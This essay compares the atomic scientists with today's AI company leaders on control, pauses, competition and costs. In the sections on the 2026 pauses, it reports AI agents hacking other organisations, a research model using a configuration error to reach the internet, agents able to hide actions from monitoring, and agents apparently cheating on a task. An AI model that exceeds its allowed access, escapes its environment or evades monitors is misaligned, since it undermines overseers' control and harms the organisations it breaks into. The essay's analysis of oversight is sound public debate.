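In early 1939 physicists still controlled their own research. Szilard asked colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and in April it reported that each fission released about three and a half neutrons. Within days two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive. Once one group had published, the others saw little point in withholding their results.

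American physicists agreed to hold back papers on fission in 1940, and Szilard talked a reluctant Fermi into withholding a measurement that showed pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a test on impure graphite, chose heavy water instead, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this choice slowed them.

In the summer of 1939, Szilard also drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and asked Einstein to sign it, because he thought Einstein's name would attract more attention. According to War on the Rocks, the letter warned of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and indicated that Germany might be building them. Szilard wanted the government to keep in touch with the physicists and help them speed up their experiments. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000. Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret, but it probably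 deserves less credit, or blame, than it usually gets. The large project began only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

Once the army ran the work, the scientists could only make requests. In May 1945 Szilard travelled to South Carolina to argue for restraint with James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but failed to persuade him. The Franck Report also failed to change policy in June. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibility. General Groves held the petition until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman almost certainly never saw it.

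The petition did not represent the views of all the scientists. That July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its staff on how to use the weapon. The most popular answer, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Fewer than one in seven wanted to keep the bomb out of the war altogether.

The scientists had more influence after the war, when they could speak in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have imposed strict secrecy and let serving officers run atomic energy. Oppenheimer and Fermi were prepared to accept it, but younger scientists went to Washington to lobby congressmen against it and talked to newspapers. The bill stalled. Senator Brien McMahon introduced another, and on 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave control to five civilian commissioners.

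This was the scientists' clearest victory, but it decided only who would be in charge. The Act kept much of the secrecy the scientists disliked, and the civilian commission spent its early years mostly making bombs.

By 1949 some of the physicists had an official channel for their advice. After the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members at the October meeting said no. Six thought the United States should never make one, while Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the country to first invite others to renounce the weapon. The commissioners voted three to two against a crash programme, with Strauss in the minority. Truman overruled them in January 1950, largely because he believed the Soviet Union could build the bomb too, and American scientists tested the first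 one in 1952.

The atomic scientists had some influence over whether the government started the bomb programme and who ran it afterwards, but almost none over whether the government used the bomb or built a bigger one. It would therefore have been unfair to ask Szilard in August 1945 why he had not stopped the bombing.

### A government project and private companies

In a syndicated column that Mint carried, Peggy Noonan calls the atomic bomb project and the pursuit of AI "polar opposites" because of who was in charge. The American government started the bomb project, oversaw it and controlled the technology afterwards. Private companies started and paid for the pursuit of AI, with no official responsible for public safety overseeing it.

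Noonan's contrast is right about who was in charge, but she overrates how well the government understood its own project. Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb nearly two weeks after he became president, and most members of Congress had approved the money without knowing what it was for. Government control also gave the scientists officials they could warn, but it didn't make those officials heed the warnings. The difference that matters for the credibility argument is that the head of an AI company can both build a model and release it, whereas Oppenheimer could not choose to drop the bomb he built.

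In her War on the Rocks essay, Rebecca Gibbons likens the power to release an AI model to a president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, but she notes that a launch could kill millions within half an hour, while a released model would do harm later, through the people who misuse it. Members of Congress worried about leaving a launch to one person have introduced bills to limit a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Gibbons adds that Amodei himself argued against sole authority in June, when he called for the government to be able to stop the release of risky models.

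The comparison is perhaps a little unfair to AI executives, since a company can often withdraw a model that turns out badly, while nobody can recall a launched missile. But a company cannot withdraw a model whose weights have been released or stolen.

Boards can also check an executive, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the company's safety decisions. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days. Mint relays a New Yorker report that, before the dismissal, OpenAI's chief scientist told another director he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button".

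Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's case for slowing down and asks who should set the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei complains about, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A reader who believes Amodei is sincere could still agree, because sincerity is a poor reason to leave that decision to one man.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

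Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, so it is free to continue in a close race, when companies are most tempted to hurry. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* described the change as a choice to race rivals rather than delay risky AI.

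A few months later both companies stopped some of their work anyway, after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success.) The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and, according to *Path to Astra*, restarted it on 28 August.

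OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Staff are supposed to pause whatever the model is doing if the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic also halted some reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave safety work to its researchers in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Teams had to meet security targets before they could return to their old jobs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training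 after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public learned of the restart three weeks later. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. In its November post, OpenAI listed Astra as a model it was holding back until the model could meet the company's safety standards.

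On 30 November Amodei announced a different sort of pause. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

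Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reported that he also announced an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The legislation he outlined the same day would make every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). So Anthropic has accepted less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes for everyone. The shorter wait is reasonable if he fears losing his lead by waiting alone, but it also gives some idea of how much he will risk for safety without a law.

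These pauses show that the heads of AI companies can stop at least part of the work, even when stopping delays them and costs them money. They are weaker evidence that anyone would stop for long. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, complains that outsiders saw neither the original date for Anthropic's training run nor proof that the company had moved it, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The newsletter still accepts that the delay was real because, it says, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. But it notes that Anthropic kept releasing new Claude models to customers in September and November.

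Outside inspectors could settle some of these doubts. In a pilot review, researchers from METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the ones that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not checked the repairs. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

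### The charge that they could simply stop

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman called for limits on superintelligence. Landymore (2026) replied in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, "If only there was someone who could do something about ..." The joke is that Altman himself could act on his warning, a criticism nobody could have made of Szilard.

1. AI leaders say that the technology they are building may kill everyone.
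2. Each of them could stop building it.
3. They go on building it.
4. Anyone who believed in such a danger and could stop adding to it would stop, unless he was willing to act wrongly.
5. Therefore AI leaders do not believe their warnings, or they believe them and act wrongly.

Amodei would accept that AI could be catastrophic but object to treating the risk as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that developers are rolling "grim cosmic dice". He argues that the chance of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". If that is true, someone can believe the warning and still continue developing AI with care.

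This answer is consistent, but it leaves much unproved. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can be, or of how he would discover that it couldn't. "Very small" is also hard to reconcile with Hubinger's estimate that the risk was more than 10%. They may disagree, or Amodei may be describing what careful companies could achieve and Hubinger what he expects to happen.

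Each leader could stop his own company's work on AI, within limits. Investors could sue or try to replace him, and staff could leave for a competitor. But he could slow the work a great deal, and he could resign. None of the leaders could stop AI by himself, though critics sometimes argue as if control of one company were enough to do so.

Altman has made a real concession on pace. In September he wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Development could still be very fast under that standard. In their essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

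The claim that a sincere person would stop needs the most support. People accept serious risks for large benefits, as when a patient agrees to a dangerous operation. An AI company, unlike the patient, would be accepting the risk on everyone's behalf. That strengthens the moral objection but does not show that the leaders are lying.

The leaders' warnings may be true even if they are acting wrongly. A doctor who smokes can be right that smoking kills. His habit is some evidence that he thinks the risk is small, but he may instead be addicted or think that one more cigarette makes little difference. AI leaders offer an excuse like the last one, usually by pointing to their rivals.

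### Whether a rival would go ahead

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that if one company paused alone, this would change who led the field without giving society the deliberation it needs. It said a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to stop on the same terms and check on each other. Quartz (2026) quotes the company's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei adds that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian governments.

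Even if a rival would go ahead anyway, this argument holds only if Anthropic's participation lowers the risk. Suppose that without Anthropic the other companies would create a 20% chance of catastrophe. Anthropic is right to continue if its example makes them more careful and reduces the chance to 15%, but wrong if its competition makes everyone hurry and raises the chance to 25%. The rivals go ahead in both cases, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

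Amodei relies on the first possibility. He describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract recruits and other companies copy those practices to compete. He also admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this harm outweighs the benefit. In his view, Anthropic's safety practices are still woefully inadequate, and competitors can copy good practices from a company in second place.

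The AI companies helped create the rivals they now worry about. Altman argued in 2015 that somebody other than Google should build AI first, and OpenAI followed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk, who had helped start OpenAI, later founded xAI. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted by Atlas Daily, argues that the companies stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary promises law.

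The atomic scientists also argued that a rival might build the weapon first. Fission had been discovered in Berlin, Germany had excellent physicists, and in 1939 refugees such as Szilard had good reason to fear a German bomb. The fear turned out to be mistaken, because the German army had given up on a bomb by 1942 and left the physicists to work on a reactor that never ran.

The Allies learned gradually that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined only because he feared a German bomb. When he heard near the end of 1944 that Germany had given up, he asked to go home. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He is usually counted as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

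Nearly everyone else stayed at Los Alamos, where work sped up after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the first atomic test. Some scientists hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan and save lives. Others thought people had to see the weapon before governments would agree to control it. Rotblat recalled forty years later that the most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity, and that some who had doubts feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who led a research division there, later regretted that he had not even considered leaving when Germany surrendered.

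AI leaders have better evidence of competition than the physicists did, since their rivals sell models that anyone can test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke in August of a need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But a German bomb would have belonged to a wartime enemy, while OpenAI and Anthropic are competing with companies whose leaders say they would like to slow down too. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so competition from China is a serious reason against a long pause by one country, but a weaker reason against a six-week pause.

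The argument is also weaker for some dangers than for others. An American bomb could deter a German one, but being the first to build an AI system it can't control doesn't let a company protect anyone from loss of control. Amodei answers that well-built AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. That may be true, but it assumes that the leading company has built its own system well.

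What happened at Los Alamos suggests testing AI leaders by asking what they would do if the rival disappeared. *Vanity Fair*'s interviewer asked Altman whether he would press a big red button that he and all his competitors could use to pause and get safe. He replied that they would need "things like antitrust exemptions" before discussing it. Noonan takes this for evasion. American competition law does restrict agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and Amodei has also said that some forms of coordination would need government help. But the words Noonan quotes don't show whether Altman would press the button.

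The threat from authoritarian states is only one of Amodei's reasons against a pause. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely, and both reasons would still apply if every other developer stopped. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, competition explains only why he is in a hurry to build AI.

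### Whether employees are closer to the atomic scientists

Amodei identifies with Szilard, but in 1945 Szilard was a staff member who circulated a petition. In July 2026, AI company employees signed their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. People who sign such letters are in roughly the same position as the Chicago physicists. They know the technology from the inside but cannot decide what their company trains or releases. Gibbons observes that employees have asked for regulation and resigned in public, while their leaders have kept authority over releases.

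The employees' letter fared better than Szilard's petition, which ended up in a government file. Axios reported by 1 September that the companies had signed it together, and Amodei used its title for his essay that month. It is less clear whether the letter slowed anything. The summer pauses followed the break-ins, and Axios called "pacing" a more anodyne term than the alternatives. The employees probably asked for less than Szilard did, since an employer can sign their letter and continue training.

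AI employees are also freer than the physicists were. Rotblat left in silence, while Jacob Coxon publicly explained why he resigned from Anthropic. Engineers can move to a competitor, and companies find it hard to replace the best ones. Employees can therefore threaten to leave together, a power the physicists hardly used. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google let it lapse. KTVU's account of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that researchers can sometimes delay a release without any public protest.

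But unlike the physicists, many employees own shares in their companies, and they do not always want more caution than their employers do. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Lotz relays a report that some people at Anthropic had come to believe humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

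## When the dangers and the benefits arrived

Szilard warned the American government about atomic bombs in 1939, before anyone had built one. By the time he wrote for *One World or None* in 1946, his readers had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Like Szilard in 1939, AI leaders are warning of a catastrophe that has not happened, but more than a billion people already use the technology.

People who compare AI with the atomic case often fail to separate the order in which dangers and benefits arrived, how fast each spread, and what anyone had demonstrated when the warnings and promises were made. AI could, for example, spread much faster than atomic power and still have far weaker evidence behind its worst warnings.

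### The order of events

The two halves of this table run separately, so entries in the same row do not correspond.

| Date | Atomic energy | Date | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Chemists in Berlin discover fission | November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 1942 | Fermi's team starts the first reactor, in Chicago | May 2023 | AI leaders sign the one-sentence warning about extinction |
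| July and August 1945 | The United States tests a bomb, then destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki | November 2023 | ChatGPT reaches 100 million weekly users |
| December 1951 | A reactor in Idaho lights four bulbs | February 2025 | ChatGPT reaches 400 million |
| June 1954 | The Obninsk power station opens in the Soviet Union | October 2025 | ChatGPT reaches 800 million |
| August 1956 | Calder Hall, in England, begins supplying the grid | July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
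| December 1957 | Shippingport, in Pennsylvania, begins supplying the grid | September 2026 | ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion |

The user numbers come from OpenAI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 collected most of them in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), and the Russian agency ПРАЙМ also reported the September figure in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). By December, about one user in twelve was paying, counting business accounts.

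The atomic dates start with a discovery and the AI dates with a product, which makes AI look quicker than it was. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. ChatGPT followed about five years later, while the Obninsk nuclear power plant opened fifteen and a half years after the discovery of fission.

Physics did not require the bomb to come before the power station. Fermi's reactor first ran two and a half years before the first atomic test. From 1944 onwards, the reactors at Hanford, which made plutonium for the bomb, each produced hundreds of megawatts of heat, which their cooling water carried into the Columbia River. A government at war wanted plutonium and would pay almost anything for it. Electricity companies had no such urgent need for reactors, and they could already buy coal.

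Some benefits did arrive early. In August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the Oak Ridge laboratory shipped its first reactor-made carbon-14 to a cancer hospital in St Louis. Doctors and biologists had radioactive tracers years before anyone had atomic electricity, much as Franck's group had expected. But few people would have called this abundance, and when officials began to promote atomic power in the 1950s, their audiences already knew what the bomb could do.

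AI companies were selling products before anything had happened that could settle the argument about danger. Klyman and Piliero's 2024 list of differences includes that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths", which is still true. AI has caused smaller harms, though not always the expected ones. In a guide to their work published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that people widely predicted AI would soon manipulate elections, which has not happened. They add that hardly anyone foresaw that chatbots' flattery would feed some users' delusions.

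### How fast each spread

The reactors of the 1950s and 1960s were small, and nuclear power did not contribute significantly to the world's electricity until the 1970s and 1980s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). In 1973, nineteen years after Obninsk, reactors supplied about 3% of the world's electricity. Their share peaked at 17.5% in 1996, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025), and was down to 9% in 2025.

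Nuclear stations produced more electricity in 2025 than ever before, but their share of the world's electricity has fallen because other sources grew faster. The number of working reactors has also fallen, from 438 in 2002 to 404 at the start of 2026, according to RenewEconomy. But nuclear power did catch on in some countries. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* reports that France gets up to about 70% of its electricity from reactors, and that fourteen countries get at least a quarter.

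Bombs grew in power faster than reactors did. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT, and the first full test of a hydrogen device, in November 1952, had the force of about 10.4 million tons. Yields had increased nearly 700-fold in seven years, doubling about every nine months. Reactors took about twenty years to grow 200-fold, from Obninsk's 5 megawatts to about 1,000. Bombs stopped growing after 1961, when the Soviet Union tested the largest ever. As missiles became more accurate, both sides preferred smaller warheads.

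The nearest equivalent for AI is the length of task a model can complete. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The current pace is not well known. Over a year, METR's 89-day estimate implies tasks about seventeen times as long, and the Institute's estimate about seven times. By May, METR was also warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best model had reached.

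A model's time horizon measures what it can do, not how many people use it. ChatGPT has grown extraordinarily fast by the standards of other software, but PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that it neared a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had planned. That count also includes people who ask it only one question in a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to such figures because "deployment is not diffusion". A company can quickly put a capability in front of hundreds of millions of people, but changing how they work takes much longer. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using one on any given day. Narayanan makes the same point about jobs in his *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference. About 40% of American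 adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Those hours are probably a better match for a share of electricity than user numbers, because both measure how much of the work a technology does. AI may have reached a few per cent of American working hours in under two years, whereas atomic power took nineteen years to reach 3% of the world's electricity. So even by the sceptics' own number, AI does not look slow compared with atomic power, though the comparison is rough because the AI figure covers only one rich country and the atomic figure covers the whole world.

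Business surveys of AI use are hard to reconcile, partly because their questions differ. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used Census Bureau data to estimate that 11% of Americans, weighted by employment, worked for firms that used AI to produce goods and services. That share had fallen by one percentage point, with the sharpest drop at large companies. The slump was temporary, and in August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The figures are not directly comparable because the earlier estimate gives larger employers more weight.

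Goldman Sachs found much higher use when it surveyed 2,473 people who had been through its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their main operations. The 15% is more striking because owners who sign up for the course are presumably keener on new methods than most.

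### What Hiroshima settled

Before August 1945, even well-informed people could doubt that an atomic bomb would work. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, told the president that it would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in Germany's wartime uranium research, heard news of the Hiroshima bombing on 6 August while the British were holding him in an English country house. At first he refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium.

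The warnings before Hiroshima nevertheless rested on tested physics. By the time Franck's group wrote its report, physicists had measured the energy and counted the neutrons released when a nucleus splits, and had run chain reactions for two and a half years. The designers of the uranium bomb were so sure it would work that they never tested it before the air force dropped it on Hiroshima.

The physicists were less sure of the plutonium bomb, which depended on a difficult method of crushing the core with explosives. Before the test in July, scientists at Los Alamos bet on how powerful it would be, and their guesses ran from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. Oppenheimer picked 300 tons, and the actual yield was around 20,000. But their doubts were mostly about whether the explosives would crush the core evenly, and nobody in the betting pool doubted that plutonium could explode.

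The destruction of Hiroshima proved the scientists right about the weapon. *One World or None* didn't need to persuade readers that one bomb could kill tens of thousands of people, so it could concentrate on forecasting what might happen if many countries had thousands of them. Hiroshima couldn't show whether an arms race would end civilisation, because only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, and people still disagree about how close the arms race came to ending civilisation.

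AI researchers have no equivalent of the neutron count. Their scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past results, predict fairly accurately how much better a model will get at predicting text as its developers use more computing power and data. But the formulas do not predict which new abilities will appear, let alone how a model will use them.

People who expect catastrophe usually argue that an agent pursuing almost any goal has reason to get round people who try to stop it, and to acquire money and computing power, which would help with most goals. The worry is sensible, but the argument does not establish that training produces agents that pursue goals so single-mindedly. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and no measurement has yet settled the question. The agents' behaviour in July 2026 is partial evidence that some agents find ways around obstacles, but not that they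 would do so on a scale that threatened everyone.

The disagreement is about more than probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how people define it, while Geoffrey Irving thinks there is about a 50% chance that it kills everyone. By 1945, no physicist who had worked on fission thought the idea of an atomic bomb was incoherent.

The lack of a theory of how something causes harm is not evidence that it is safe. Radiation injured Marie Curie and her contemporaries when they had no good theory of how it damaged the body.

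The lack of a theory does make it harder for governments to agree on rules. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that policymakers will regulate AI without a similar disaster. The atomic case was lucky in one grim respect, because proof of the bomb's danger came when only a handful of bombs existed, and the victims, though terribly many, lived in two cities. An AI failure that did comparable damage might also alarm governments in time to act. But if the first unmistakable proof of AI's danger were people permanently losing control of it, that proof would come too late to act on.

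### What a pause would interrupt

Franck and his colleagues could contemplate doing without atomic power stations partly because none existed yet, so nobody would have lost electricity. A government that restricted AI today would take something away from people who already use it.

*How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey from the same year in which 78% of small businesses using AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber lobbies for businesses and against many kinds of regulation, and the respondents had good reason to exaggerate. If only 15% of Goldman Sachs's keen group have fully built AI into their main operations, most small firms could probably go back to their old methods without much trouble, though that may change in a few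 years.

A pause in training, however, would not take away the models these users already have. When OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in 2026, their customers kept using the existing models and got the next improvement a few weeks later than they otherwise would have. Advocates on both sides sometimes talk as though any pause would mean withdrawing models that people already depend on.

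Atomic power eventually raised the harder problem too, of how to give up a technology already in wide use. Germany's government agreed with the electricity companies in 2000 to phase out their reactors, reversed course in 2010, reversed again after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, and closed the last three in April 2023. Giving up a technology that had supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity took over twenty years, and Germans still argue about whether it was wise. If a serious danger were found in AI systems that hospitals and banks used every day, a government would have to act much faster, but it would face much the same resistance.

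### Parts of the promise that people can check

Early use makes a technology harder to restrict, but it also gives people evidence for judging promises about it. When Strauss made his forecast in September 1954, his audience had nothing to check it against. The world's only atomic power station, at Obninsk, was less than three months old and about as powerful as two modern wind turbines.

Altman's audience can check promises of abundance against AI's results so far. Economists working with the US National Bureau of Economic Research asked executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their business. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese account of the study, reports that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% said it had made no difference to productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives thought it had raised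 sales per employee by 0.29%. They expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three years, though 60% expected no rise.

That is far from abundance, but the survey, finished in January 2026, covers 2023 to 2025, before companies had agents that could work on a task for many hours. The executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it, so some may not have known what their staff were doing with it. But in Goldman Sachs's survey, 93% of the owners who used AI said it had helped their business. The two results are compatible, because a tool can save an owner an hour of irritating work without changing what the business earns.

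People can also check some old forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, and that it was "completely obvious" AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Narayanan's slides compare this with projections that American radiology will keep growing for decades. AI did get good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans to order, talk to other doctors and deal with cases that fit no pattern. Hinton knew far more about the software than about the job. His warnings about extinction concern a different subject and may still be right, but his radiology forecast is a reason to be cautious about any AI expert's timetable for other people's work.

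The most ambitious promises cannot yet be tested this way. Amodei's predicted fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five to ten years would begin only once AI as powerful as he imagines exists, so slow progress in medicine up to now does not count against his prediction.

### "Too cheap to meter" and the price of a finished task

Households pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour, even in France. Power from the Shippingport reactor cost roughly ten times as much as power from coal, which the plant's owners could excuse because it was the first of its kind in the United States. By the end of 1963, the promise of cheap nuclear power seemed to be coming true. A New Jersey company ordered a reactor at Oyster Creek because it expected the plant to produce cheaper power than coal without a subsidy, and other companies ordered dozens more reactors over the next few years.

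The price at Oyster Creek was misleading because General Electric had offered to build the whole plant for a fixed sum. It and Westinghouse signed contracts like this to create a market, and lost a great deal of money on them. Utilities then began paying the real costs, and the 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates. Engineers were designing much larger plants before they had experience of running the small ones, and regulators changed the rules during construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. High interest rates made every delay more expensive. The two most recent American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget of roughly $14 billion.

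These costs could be lowered. South Korea reduced its own for decades by repeatedly building similar reactors. Construction times also vary. According to the World Nuclear Association, of the three reactors that joined the grid in 2025, a Chinese one took 62 months to build and an Indian one took 163.

Uranium fuel did turn out to be cheap, but it is a small part of what a nuclear station costs. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating had said in the 1950s that fuel was also a small part of the customer's bill. Most of the money goes on building the plant, and customers also pay for wires, repairs and staff.

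AI companies charge by the token, and the price of a token has fallen far faster than the price of electricity ever did. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4. Sixteen months later it charged 15 cents for a smaller model that matched or came close to GPT-4 on many tests. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, which puts Altman's tenfold near the low end.

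Customers want finished work, though, and its price is harder to determine. Suppose an AI agent uses two million tokens on each attempt at a job, at $3 a million. Each attempt costs $6, so if half of them succeed, each success costs $12. If someone who earns $60 an hour also spends twenty minutes checking every attempt, including the failures, that adds $40 per success, for a total of $52. If the tokens were free, the finished job would still cost $40, just as a power company with free uranium would still have to pay for wires and staff.

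In May 2026, Google advertised that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The agents used 2.6 billion tokens, or about 35 cents per million. Writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) credit Google for publishing the cost, since many companies don't. But the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not report how many attempts it took to write. The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run. Students also commonly build simple operating systems as an exercise, and many finished examples are online, but Google did not check whether the agents had copied any. The $916.92 apparently excludes the earlier runs and the salaries of everyone who prepared the successful one.

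The price of a token may also understate what it costs to produce. PYMNTS relays a report that OpenAI expected to spend $25 billion more in 2026 than it took in. Much of that money goes on training and data centres, so the shortfall does not prove that the company sells tokens at a loss. But buyers in 1963 assumed that General Electric's price reflected the cost of a reactor, and AI's customers could be making the same mistake.

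Cheap tokens mean cheap results when nobody needs to check the work or a computer can check it. Translating a menu costs almost nothing, and a programmer's tests can catch many faults in code. Altman's slogan is already nearly true for small jobs like these. It is least true for work where mistakes can do serious harm, such as diagnosing a patient or designing a bridge, and where someone must still take responsibility for the answer.

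### The case for slow adoption

The best-known argument that AI's benefits will come slowly is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is, and they expect it eventually to change most jobs. They think this will take decades even if the models keep improving quickly, because most of the delay comes from outside the models.

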